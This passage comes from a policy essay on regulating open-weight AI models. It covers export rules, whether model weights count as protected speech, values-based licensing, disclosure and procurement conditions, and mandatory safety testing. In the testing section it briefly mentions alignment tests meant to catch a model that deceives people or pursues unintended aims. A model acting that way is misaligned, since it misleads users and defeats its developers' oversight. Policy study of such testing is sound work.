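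Cheung and Wang observe that the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* recounts that an export rule issued in January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published ones, because officials thought their benefits outweighed their risks. In May 2025, the government moved to drop the whole rule. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* notes that the exemption gave developers a reason to publish, since publication freed their weights from control. A safety review that covers only closed models likewise makes publishing weights, which nobody can undo, easier than keeping them closed.

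MacCarthy argues that banning a dangerous open model would have some effect. The United States could order download sites and cloud companies to drop it. This would not stop every criminal, but it would make the model unattractive to ordinary businesses, much as gun laws work without disarming everyone. This reasoning is stronger for values than for weapons. One determined criminal can do great damage with a banned model, but a model's opinions matter mainly because schools, offices and app makers use it, and they generally obey the law.

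### Whether weights are speech

Americans who object to licensing model weights often appeal to the First Amendment right to free speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the State Department refused him permission. According to Lawfare, a district court held that the program's source code was speech and that the licensing requirement was an unconstitutional restraint on publishing it.

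Programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, but nobody can read a model's weights, which are trillions of numbers that reveal very little until a computer runs them. Against this, another Lawfare article argues that language models are made from human expression and can qualify for the strongest free-speech protection, under which a restriction survives only if it serves a compelling purpose and is no broader than necessary. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. A chatbot may name a favourite Beatle that nobody at its developer would have picked, so its answers are hard to treat as the company's messages, but some AI laws could still be unconstitutional. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open and would build free-speech protections into any licensing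 system regardless.

A licence based on a model's values would be much harder to defend in court than one based on a test for biological weapons. American judges are most suspicious of laws that favour one point of view. If a citizens' assembly could stop a company from publishing a model because of its answers on abortion, the state would be enforcing the assembly's opinion against the company's. Requiring a supermajority would not help, since the right to free speech is meant to protect people from large majorities too.

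The objection also applies outside American law. R1 shows how a legal rule about values can affect a model. A democratically adopted rule would have a better claim to represent the public, but officials would still decide which opinions a model may express.

A law could more safely regulate the procedure. It might require developers of widely used models to publish which contested values they tried to build in, whom they consulted, and what they changed as a result, without giving anyone the power to reject what they report. Companies might challenge even that as forced speech. Some would run surveys that look impressive and change nothing, but the disclosures would let outsiders see this.

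Public bodies can also set conditions on what they buy, which needs no licence. A school authority could refuse to mark essays with a model unless its developer had consulted people like the pupils' families or the school could replace the contested values itself. Moonshot could still publish K3 without meeting that condition, but the authority wouldn't have to use it. Such a rule would protect people who can't choose which model is used to judge them, while leaving everyone else free to download what they like.

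### Proposals for testing, not for a public say

None of the main proposals for open weights in the 2026 dispute would have developers consult the public about values. The closest is probably Amodei's call for alignment tests, which could show that a model deceives people or pursues aims its makers never intended. But a model can pass such a test by following values that a few employees picked. MacCarthy wants "public accountability" for a government programme that assesses and reduces risk. Özcan and colleagues would widen access to weights as a developer shows they are safe. A Massachusetts bill that Anthropic supported would have required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports of the results, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

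Safety is a good place to begin. People who disagree about abortion can agree that a chatbot shouldn't help anyone start a pandemic, and perhaps rival governments can too. Anthropic acknowledges in its statement that testing would have to be global to be effective, and Amodei thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because it has as much to lose as anyone. The American and Chinese governments have no similar interest in agreeing on what a model should tell people about Taiwan, and the rest of the world might not like whatever they agreed on.

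However, mandatory testing would create a pause of some weeks between training a model and publishing it. In that time, a developer could show the model's answers to a representative group of people and still have time to retrain it. Moonshot had an eleven-day pause of this kind with K3, which was too short for much consultation but long enough to find out which answers people objected to most.
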